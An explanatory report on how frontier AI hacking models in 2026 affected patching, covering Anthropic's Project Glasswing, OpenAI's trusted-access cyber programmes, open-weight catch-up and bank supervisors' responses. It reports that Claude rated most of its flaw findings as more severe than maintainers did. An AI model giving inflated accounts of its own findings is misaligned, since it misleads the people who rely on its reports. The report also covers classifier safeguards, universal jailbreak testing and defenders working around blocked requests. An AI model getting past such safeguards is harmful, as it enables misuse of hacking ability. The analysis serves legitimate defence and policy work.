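Suppose a hospital has b = 1%, B = $200,000, h = 0.01% and A = $2 million. On average, skipping the tests costs $2,000 and each day of delay costs $200, so testing is worthwhile if it takes no more than ten days. If AI makes attacks ten times as likely, the limit falls to one day. These figures are invented, but they show why waiting could have been the right choice for a careful administrator in 2019 but the wrong one now. The limit also depends on the flaw, because h is close to zero for a machine that attackers can't reach.

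CISA keeps its three-day deadline manageable by applying it to few vulnerabilities. At one large agency it analysed, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Agencies that rush fewer patches have more time to test the rest. That 1% share could grow if AI makes more flaws easy to exploit automatically.

Some equipment can't be patched quickly. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance dates, and only the manufacturer may be able to change their software. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical programs in languages such as Rust, which rule out many common memory errors. That would reduce the number of patches needed, but it takes years and doesn't help a hospital with a scanner already installed. Until the manufacturer supplies an update, the hospital can disconnect the scanner from the internet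 or accept the risk.

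## Giving defenders the strongest hacking models first

A model that can turn a published patch into an exploit can also search software for flaws that nobody has reported. If the people who maintain the software get the model first, they can repair some of these flaws before criminals have a comparable model. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and later tested on patches for Firefox and Windows. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing and kept the model off general sale.

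Withholding a model does little good if similar tools are already on sale, as they were when OpenAI held back Voice Engine. Mythos Preview seemed better at hacking than the public models, so Anthropic could give defenders extra time and choose which ones got it.

### Who had access, and from when

Anthropic's launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

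The partners mostly searched their own code. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report from that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Outsiders can't check most of these figures because the partners kept the details private to avoid helping attackers.

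On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included industries mostly missing from the first, such as power, water and healthcare.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of this class in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5, with the restrictions on hacking lifted, went to Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the classifiers on any request. However, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards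 one in a short test.

Customers then lost access to both models for almost three weeks. Anthropic switched them off on 12 June because of a US export order and began restoring access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

### OpenAI's broader programme

OpenAI gave access to many more people and varied what each could do. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks who a customer is and lets verified defenders make requests that the ordinary product would refuse. In April, OpenAI extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses legitimate security work less often, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. When GPT-5.5 followed, OpenAI recommended that most security teams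 use the standard model with trusted access, and offered a separate GPT-5.5-Cyber for more specialised work.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reported that by June, OpenAI had concluded that its models found flaws faster than people could fix them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools that find flaws and write patches. For open-source software, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits started a project in which engineers review the model's findings before maintainers see them, then help fix the flaws (OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026)). More than 30 open-source projects joined, including the programming languages Go and Python.

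OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), published on 10 August, announced wider access through security companies, which can build the models into products their customers already use. OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports OpenAI's own count of more than 500,000 findings "logged as fixed" in 30,000 codebases between March and June, or about 17 per codebase. A finding is not necessarily a flaw that an attacker could use, so the count is a poor measure of how much safer the software became.

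### How many flaws maintainers repaired

Anthropic publishes more detail about one part of Glasswing, its own search of open-source software. A suspected flaw goes through these steps:

1. A Claude model reports a crash or a possible vulnerability. Anthropic counts each distinct one as a finding.
2. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, rates its severity and writes a report. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, sometimes because they have asked for it.
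3. The maintainers read the report, write a patch and release it.
4. Users install the new version. Anthropic's public dashboard stops counting before this step.

The table uses three sets of figures. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and patches in May. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) analysed what appears to be the 26 August update. The latest figures are from Anthropic (2026).

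| | 22 May | Late August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in open-source software | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reports as a share of findings | 6.9% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6.1% | 18% | 12.4% |
| Patches as a share of findings | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

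Maintainers had never heard of most of the flaws, so the low share in the last row doesn't mean they ignored 98% of them. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 findings, about one in six. They confirmed 94.2% of these as real, but that rate may not hold for the rest, since Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The firms' confirmed findings had led to only 1,862 reports. Some of the other confirmed findings were already known, and Anthropic says many more are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

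Maintainers prioritized serious bugs. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported bugs of high or critical severity (14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Anthropic wrote that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. But Glasswing was only six weeks old, and the average presumably covers only bugs that had already been patched, so it would leave out repairs that were taking longer.

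Maintainers did not patch bugs faster as more reports came in. Between 22 May and late August, the number of reports grew by about 7 a day and the number of patches by 3.4. From then until 2 November, reports grew by about 41 a day and patches by 3.1. Patches lag behind reports, so some of the autumn's work will appear later, but the steady rate suggests that maintainers were already doing about as much as they could. At three patches a day, they would need about four years to fix the 4,458 reported bugs that have no patch. The real backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are wrong or unimportant and will never need a patch.

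### Why two counts of the patches disagree

Besides the dashboard's totals, Anthropic publishes a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a hash of the details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the entry.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 2,736 entries in the ledger, or 10.5% of all findings at the time. Only 202 were marked "fixed", although the dashboard listed 421 patches. He also found that the ledger's lists of public advisories were inconsistent, and wondered whether Anthropic had used AI to maintain the ledger without reviewing it properly.

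Timing probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a bug as patched once a patch appears after the report, even if nobody has announced it. The ledger reveals the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure window closes, normally 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch. A bug patched in early August could therefore already be in the dashboard's total while the ledger still listed it only as reported.

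But the windows for all 421 patched bugs should normally have closed by 10 October, 45 days after the August update. On 2 November the ledger still listed only 217 as fixed, and the dashboard's total had risen to 629. Anthropic reserves the right to extend windows, as VulnCheck noted in June, and may have extended some of these. It has also marked 1,654 entries as duplicates of other findings, and some of the patched bugs may be among them. Both could explain the rest of the gap, but Anthropic has not published a reconciliation.

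The dashboard's figure of 629 is the better estimate of how many bugs maintainers have patched, while 217 is the number that outsiders can find marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the lower number as the programme's result after seven months. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and found it partly justified and partly a misreading. It also pointed out that neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

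### Why Mozilla was faster than the volunteers

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from an average of about 30 a month over the previous 14 months. Much of the increase came from AI. Anthropic reports that, while testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, which came out that month. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Opus 4.6.

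A company that searches its own code can skip much of the work in Anthropic's process. Mozilla's engineers can run the model, reproduce a crash, look up who wrote that part of the browser and assign the repair to a paid colleague. They know which parts of the code an attacker can reach, and they have automated tests that show whether a patch breaks anything. If the model produces five reports of the same bug, one person can merge them before anybody else sees them.

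A volunteer who maintains a small program has to decide whether a problem reported by a stranger is real, find spare time to fix it, and avoid breaking other programs that depend on hers. The code may have been written by someone who left years ago. A project with two volunteers can't move several engineers to security work for a month, as Mozilla could. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

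Other companies' results fit this explanation. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool companies use to search their own code, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with it. They used Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, so the speed cannot have come from access to Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release.

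Companies generally announce what they fixed but not how many known flaws remain, so nobody can calculate Mozilla's repair rate and compare it with the volunteers' 12.4%. Epoch AI's successful attacks in September and October showed that Firefox was still vulnerable after the April repairs.

Hacking ability of roughly this kind became available in an open-weight model in August 2026. Firefox's repairs came four months earlier, in April, so their R is −4 months. The 421 open-source bugs on the dashboard in late August were also patched just in time. Thousands of others were still unpatched and have no defence date yet.

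### How long the lead lasted

Mythos Preview led rival closed models only briefly, at least on some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month, and CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, compares the two in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI turned off the closed models' external filters and tested them on ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs web programs and measures how much control of the browser the model gains. CTF-Archive is a set of hacking puzzles.

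| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive, hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, June 2026) | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5's advantage on the puzzles was small enough to be chance, while Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. GPT-5.5 was public, so a criminal who could get past its filters didn't have to wait for Anthropic to release a model.

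The lead over open-weight models matters more in the long run, because nobody can add filters to a copy that a criminal already has. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, which has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

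AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and none includes defenders who fight back. It also warns that the lag may change, since the closed models that the open ones matched came out before the large jump in April. The Decoder reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research put the open-weight lag at 5.7 months.

Z.ai lengthened defenders' lead a little by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners could use the model under supervision. Axios reported that Z.ai's models had already found more than 2,400 flaws and that the company offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Glasswing had followed much the same plan with a far longer delay. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and would have come out after 129 days without the pause.

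In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 found known flaws slightly more often than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was worse than both at building exploits. It had probably not caught up overall. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, which puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

Another open-weight model may have caught up by December. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost seven months after the Glasswing announcement. Sebastian Raschka calculated that no closed model on public sale had reached its general score before September, so it scored higher than Fable 5 had in June. A model this strong is probably at or near Mythos Preview's level in hacking too, but there seems to be no public test that compares the two directly. The best estimate of Glasswing's lead over open-weight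 models is therefore five to seven months, depending on whether GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as the first to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### Doubts about Anthropic's claims

Some security specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated both the danger and the benefit. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also found it odd that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

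A reader replied that without those details, Schneier could not know that the model was no better. CAISI's later results support Anthropic on building exploits and Schneier on the puzzles, but neither test measures how well a model finds unknown flaws in a large program. Mozilla's experience with Firefox is closer to that task and suggests a big improvement over Opus 4.6, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

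His objection about secrecy is harder to answer, since publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. The ledger is a reasonable compromise because it commits Anthropic to a description of each flaw before the public can read it. But outsiders can't tell from a hash whether a flaw is real or serious, so they have to trust Anthropic and the firms it hires until the details appear. By November the dashboard named about a hundred flaws, in programs such as Linux, OpenSSL and LibreOffice, and readers could check those for themselves.

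Schneier's readers also discussed why Anthropic did not attach a patch to every report. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. But a maintainer still has to understand and test each patch, and a bad one can add a new flaw or break other people's software.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws) that credited Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of them.

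The small number of attacks could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them before anyone attacked. The 0.5% also leaves out flaws that partners found without crediting Anthropic. Epoch AI found that after the Mythos Preview announcement, the monthly number of serious new CVEs from all sources rose to more than 3.5 times the earlier record. That rise includes flaws found with other companies' models, so Glasswing's share of it is unclear.

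There is better evidence that Claude overrated the flaws it found. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. But the firms Anthropic hired agreed with Claude's rating on 88% of the 1,868 findings that both rated. Anthropic explains that maintainers apply their own rules, which Claude cannot see. Maintainers usually know best how people use their software, though a busy volunteer may be tempted to rate a flaw as minor.

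Garrity also doubted the high rate of confirmed findings, because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is weak, because a duplicate is usually a real flaw that Claude found twice, and an entry can count as withdrawn merely because Anthropic edited its description. But the 94.2% includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it overstates how useful the reports are to maintainers. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This will happen more often the longer findings wait for review.

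### The curl reports

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview initially reported five vulnerabilities in it. According to Garrity's summary of Stenberg's account, one was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were mistakes. Five reports are too few to judge the model, and curl is unusually well tested, with few flaws left to find.

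On 8 October Anthropic began offering maintainers the model's reports without waiting for human reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free, regular scans for projects that ask for them. Reviewers had examined about 6,000 of the 29,000 findings by then and could not keep up. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, confirms that the service sends unreviewed reports.

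VulnCheck objects that this moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Of 34 published reports on curl, Stenberg's project decided that 15 described vulnerabilities and 19 did not. That is a good result for a program that experts have searched for decades, but someone at curl had to read all 34. Projects can choose whether to take part, so the service suits those with time to sort the reports. It does nothing for projects that are already overwhelmed, which have the longest queues. OpenAI and Trail of Bits review findings first and help with the patch, which is easier on maintainers but needs far more skilled people for each project.

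### Defenders left outside

How long a lead defenders had depended on when they joined the programme. Launch partners had Mythos Preview for 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. A water company that joined on 2 June had it for at most 87. A hospital outside the programme could buy Fable 5 from June, but the filters sent its questions about hacking to Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

Safeguards can hinder defenders even in an emergency. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in that involved OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Investigators have to examine malicious code and reconstruct the attack, so their requests look much like an attacker's. Trusted-access programmes are supposed to solve this problem, but only for people who joined before they needed help.

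Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, defended the restrictions on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare for a model that had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Those flaws existed whether or not Anthropic released the model, and an immediate release would have let attackers look for them at the same time as Microsoft and Apple. The repair figures partly support him. Mozilla used the time well, and a general release in April would have set thousands more people looking for flaws when open-source maintainers already had too few people to fix them.

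Ee and Kraprayoon also think restricted access is useful but far from enough. In a 2025 report, they proposed giving such models first to a small group much like the Glasswing partners. They now argue that the chosen companies were among those best able to protect themselves, while hospitals, ports and water utilities often lack staff who could use the model even if they had it. Restrictions also delay the model's benefits for everyone else and make the developer's claims harder to check.

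They want governments to decide which essential services need help first, pay for tools built for those services, and send engineers to install them. A US government project is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. They estimated that open-weight models would catch up in about eight months, which was probably too generous. They also warn that training enough skilled people could take years, so a government that waits until a developer withholds its next model would start too late.

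## Bank supervisors and governments after April 2026

Unlike Anthropic, bank supervisors can inspect a bank, order it to repair its systems and often fine it if it refuses. They also learned of Claude Mythos Preview more than four months before anyone could download an open-weight model with roughly similar hacking ability, so they had a chance to act first.

### From the Treasury meeting to the July letter

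On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting. The date comes from a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to be sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. They invited the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among Anthropic's named launch partners, could not attend.

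Officials could move this fast partly because Anthropic had already discussed the model's hacking abilities with them, and because many of the executives happened to be in Washington for a meeting of their lobby group. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed on television that officials had met the executives. Bloomberg's account describes a warning but mentions no new requirement.

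The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about the safety of the financial system, not that dispute.

Hassett said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Nine weeks later, Anthropic began selling a filtered model of the same class. Three days after that, a US export order led the company to switch it off, so Anthropic and the government probably had no firm timetable.

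The Bank of Canada met the country's large banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with banks and insurers. On 15 May, the Bank of England, Britain's Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, said in a joint statement that current frontier models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to get better at repairing many flaws quickly, to check the open-source software and suppliers they depend on, and to consider whether they had suitable insurance.

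The British authorities added in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) agrees that the statement contains no new requirements, but calls it a clear signal of how the FCA will interpret existing ones. A bank that is hacked next year could find it hard to justify ignoring the advice.

National cyber agencies also gave advice. A reading list that the European Central Bank (ECB) sent to banks on 7 July includes an advisory from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on the risks of frontier models and an Australian government notice on their effect on cyber security. It also includes a joint statement from the Five Eyes agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and three articles from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of them on preparing for a "vulnerability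 patch wave". The list shows only that these documents existed by then, and some may be older than Mythos.

The table separates meetings and advice from duties and from changes that banks actually made.

| Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Event | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US officials warn the heads of large banks | meeting |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada meets Canadian banks | meeting |
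| by 13 May | 36 | some large US banks patch certain flaws in days instead of weeks | change made |
| 15 May | 38 | British authorities publish their statement | advice on existing rules |
| by 7 July | 91 at most | Five Eyes, Singaporean and Australian notices | advice |
| 7 July | 91 | EU risk board publishes a warning | warning, not binding |
| 7 July | 91 | ECB demands action plans from banks | supervisory demand under existing law |
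| 31 October | 207 | deadline for the plans | plans, not yet repairs |
| by 4 December | 241 | HSBC stops optional system changes | change made |
| 5 December | 242 | Standard Chartered suspends online banking to add protections | change under way |

### Why European officials expected patching to fail

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which brings together the EU's central banks and financial supervisors, looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It raised its rating of the danger from cyber attacks from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The board adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, together with the ECB's letter. The warning already mentions the ECB's deadline of 31 October, so the two institutions evidently worked on the texts together.

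The European Systemic Risk Board argues in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (ESRB, 2026) that banks' patching routines are designed for a manageable number of flaws. A bank ranks the flaws by risk, tests each patch and then installs it. If many critical patches arrive at once, the bank has to either leave systems exposed or risk an outage by testing less.

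A simple calculation shows how sharply the delay depends on spare capacity. If a bank has a backlog of B flaws, repairs c a week and learns of a new ones each week, it clears the backlog in

T = B / (c − a) weeks

Suppose a bank normally learns of 30 flaws a week and can repair 40. An AI model then finds 1,000 old flaws in its systems. With ten repairs a week to spare, the bank needs 100 weeks to catch up. If it doubles its capacity to 80, it has 50 to spare and needs 20 weeks. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why supervisors care so much about staffing, since a team that was just large enough in 2025 would fall years behind after one thorough scan.

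The ESRB expects AI to help defenders gradually over the next few years, but it thinks attackers will benefit sooner because they don't have to test anything or keep a payment system running.

### What the ECB asked for

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the heads of the "significant institutions", the hundred or so large banking groups that the ECB supervises directly. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told each bank to assess how the new threat affected it and to submit an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to set out concrete measures and the resources, responsibilities and deadlines for them.

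She listed four areas for immediate work:

- **Exposed systems:** find out which systems outsiders can reach, including suppliers' software and open-source components, and protect the outer defences first.
- **Patching:** prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches, with enough staff and with rules that let urgent fixes through quickly. Contracts with suppliers should allow for this too.
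- **Monitoring:** watch access records and network traffic for signs of a break-in, with the help of AI tools where these are safe to use.
- **Money, training and suppliers:** check whether budgets and staff are sufficient, and whether suppliers are ready to patch faster.

Two further areas of work are structural and will take longer. The first is dividing networks so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot easily reach the rest, and replacing old systems that no longer receive patches. The second is practising recovery. Buch suggests exercises in which a fast attack uses unknown flaws or a cloud provider fails, and she wants banks to share what they learn with each other.

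Most of the annex offers specific measures only "for consideration", and Buch sets no maximum time for installing a patch. The US directive of June, by contrast, gives federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. A European bank could promise ten days or thirty, and its supervisors would have to decide whether that was fast enough. One argument for this flexibility is that a fixed limit suits a web server better than a forty-year-old payment system. But it makes banks harder to compare and leaves outsiders without a set deadline to check them against.

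### What supervisors gave up in return

Supervision takes up the time of the technical staff who have to do the repairs. The ECB therefore postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider, bank by bank, rescheduling inspections and previously ordered repairs in less urgent areas.

This was probably a good trade, because a questionnaire can identify weaknesses but not fix them, and the action plans should contain some of the same information. However, the ECB gets its usual comparable answers five months late, in a year when conditions are changing quickly. Buch still told banks to deal without delay with problems that earlier inspections and a 2024 cyber stress test had found in the areas that now mattered most.

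### The letter's legal force

In the letter, Buch writes that the ECB "is calling on" banks to make plans and "expects" them to act. She bases this on an existing EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA has applied since January 2025 and requires financial firms to manage their IT risks, report serious incidents, test their defences and supervise their technology suppliers.

Banks still treat such a letter as close to an order, because the supervisor that sends it also inspects them and decides how much capital they need. If a bank ignores the letter, the ECB can issue a formal decision and fine the bank for breaching that decision. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) describes the plans as a requirement and the letter as a "material escalation". The letter covers only significant institutions, but the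 law firm expected Germany's BaFin and other national supervisors to make similar demands of smaller banks.

The ESRB's warning has less force because it doesn't require banks or supervisors to do anything. The EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets endorsed it and named DORA as the basis for managing the risk, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*. A month earlier, they had reported that relatively few of the serious IT incidents firms disclosed under DORA were cyber attacks. That is reassuring about the past, but it is weak evidence of how well firms' defences would cope with attackers who have a much better model.

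### Faster patching at the largest American banks

Some banks had started repairs before any European supervisor wrote to them. In mid-May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that Mythos was finding several hundred to several thousand flaws of low to moderate severity. In some cases, banks were taking days to install patches that might previously have waited for weeks.

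The story relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has published average patching times that could confirm it. It is also unclear whether the number of flaws is for one bank or several combined. But a senior bank regulator told Reuters that the model was as powerful as officials had expected, and the sources had little reason to publicize weaknesses in their own systems.

Banks had to take minor flaws seriously because Mythos was good at combining them. Suppose one flaw reveals employees' usernames, another allows unlimited password guesses, and a third lets any employee open an administrator's files. Each might be rated low on its own, but together they could let an outsider take control of an important system. A bank that fixes only the flaws rated "critical" would remain vulnerable to this attack.

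Finding such combinations required learning how to use the model as well as having access to it. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, one of Anthropic's launch partners, said his team spent a whole weekend working out how best to use the model before looking for bugs.

### Outages and a freeze on other work

Reuters' sources warned in May that banks might have to take systems offline more often. In the clearest example, Standard Chartered suspended online and mobile banking in several countries in December while it added security measures. Customers in Asia and Africa lost access, and the disruption in Singapore lasted more than 24 hours, according to *网安威胁正烧向银行？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. The bank called the step precautionary and did not say what prompted it.

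Singapore's rules allow a bank's critical systems at most four hours of unplanned downtime a year. A suspension the bank chooses may not count as unplanned, but the case shows how two sensible aims of supervision can conflict, since banks will hesitate to make urgent repairs if regulators punish every long outage. The Monetary Authority of Singapore had put the financial sector on heightened alert days earlier, after several attacks. It said AI tools were helping criminals attack more targets faster.

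HSBC has instead halted optional changes to its systems until the end of the year to free up staff, and has moved all available technology staff to cyber defence, according to EconoTimes' *HSBC Puts Nonmandatory System Changes on Hold for Cybersecurity Push* (2026). The bank said no particular incident was behind the decision. A freeze also reduces the chance of breaking something while engineers are busy with patches. But HSBC can't keep it up for long, because some of the postponed work presumably replaces the old systems that are hardest to defend.

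The British government has also begun to prepare customers for outages. Its AI minister advised people to open a second bank account because AI-related disruption could leave millions without access to their money (Woollacott, 2026, *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). In Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, this is a remedy because it limits the harm after an attack succeeds. It costs the government nothing, but it works only if the two banks don't depend on the same supplier. It is least helpful to people who have too little money to keep some in reserve.

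### What the repairs cost

No total is available for what banks have spent, but the price of Mythos Preview gives some idea of one part of the cost. Reuters reports that the model cost $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) it read and $125 per million it wrote, five times the price of Opus 4.7.

A hypothetical bank with 50 million lines of code, at ten tokens a line, would pay $12,500 for the model to read everything once. If the model read the code ten times and wrote 500 million tokens of notes and test programs, the bill would be $187,500. A real search could need many more readings, but even ten times that sum would be modest for a large bank. Anthropic's promised $100 million in credits for its partners covered the search but not the repairs, which probably cost far more because engineers have to test every patch and replace software that its maker no longer supports.

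A much larger estimate covers encryption, which is a separate job from patching. The Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on such projects, thinks that quickly upgrading the encryption that protects customers' data could cost the banking industry $25 billion, according to 财联社. Bankers resent having to pay for repairs that AI companies have made urgent. Dimon compared relying on frontier models for protection to buying fire extinguishers from an arsonist.

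### Small banks and European banks

In May, the banks with access to Mythos were some of the largest in the United States. Besides JPMorgan, Reuters named Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley. Its sources said that smaller banks lacked the money and processing power to use the model, and that larger banks were passing on some of what they found.

If JPMorgan finds a flaw in a common database program, a small bank in Ohio that uses the same program can install the same patch. Such findings help much less with a program that only the small bank uses, or with a mistake in how it has set up its network. Many small banks also rent their main software from a supplier and may never see its code, in which case the supplier needs the model more than the bank does.

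European officials worried about access for a different reason. The ESRB complained that the leading AI companies were all outside the EU, which left the EU dependent on decisions made elsewhere. It asked for measures to give the EU and its member countries adequate access to new models, and objected to arrangements that would give access to only some countries or some kinds of institution, because these would help fragment the EU's single market in finance.

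Recent events supported the complaint. When the ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June, the US export order had kept Anthropic's two newest models switched off for 13 days, which showed that a foreign government could interrupt the service without consulting any European supervisor.

Access on equal terms would not have solved everything. The ESRB also warned that institutions with fewer resources and specialists could have weaknesses that endanger the whole system. A small bank with two engineers and a list of 1,000 flaws would still have taken a long time to fix them.

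### The plans submitted by 31 October

On 9 November the ECB told the euro area's finance ministers that it was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry (ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026)). That was nine days after the deadline, so it is too early to expect results. The plans are confidential, so outsiders will learn whether they were any good mainly from what the ECB publishes about them as a group, and later from how often banks suffer break-ins.

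Other evidence suggests that the banks had a lot to address in their plans. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave poor scores to nearly three quarters. A deficiency can be anything from incomplete paperwork to a serious security flaw, so the 92% figure doesn't mean that nearly every bank is easy to attack. The review must also rest largely on information from before the plans were due, but comparing it with next year's scores could show whether banks have improved.

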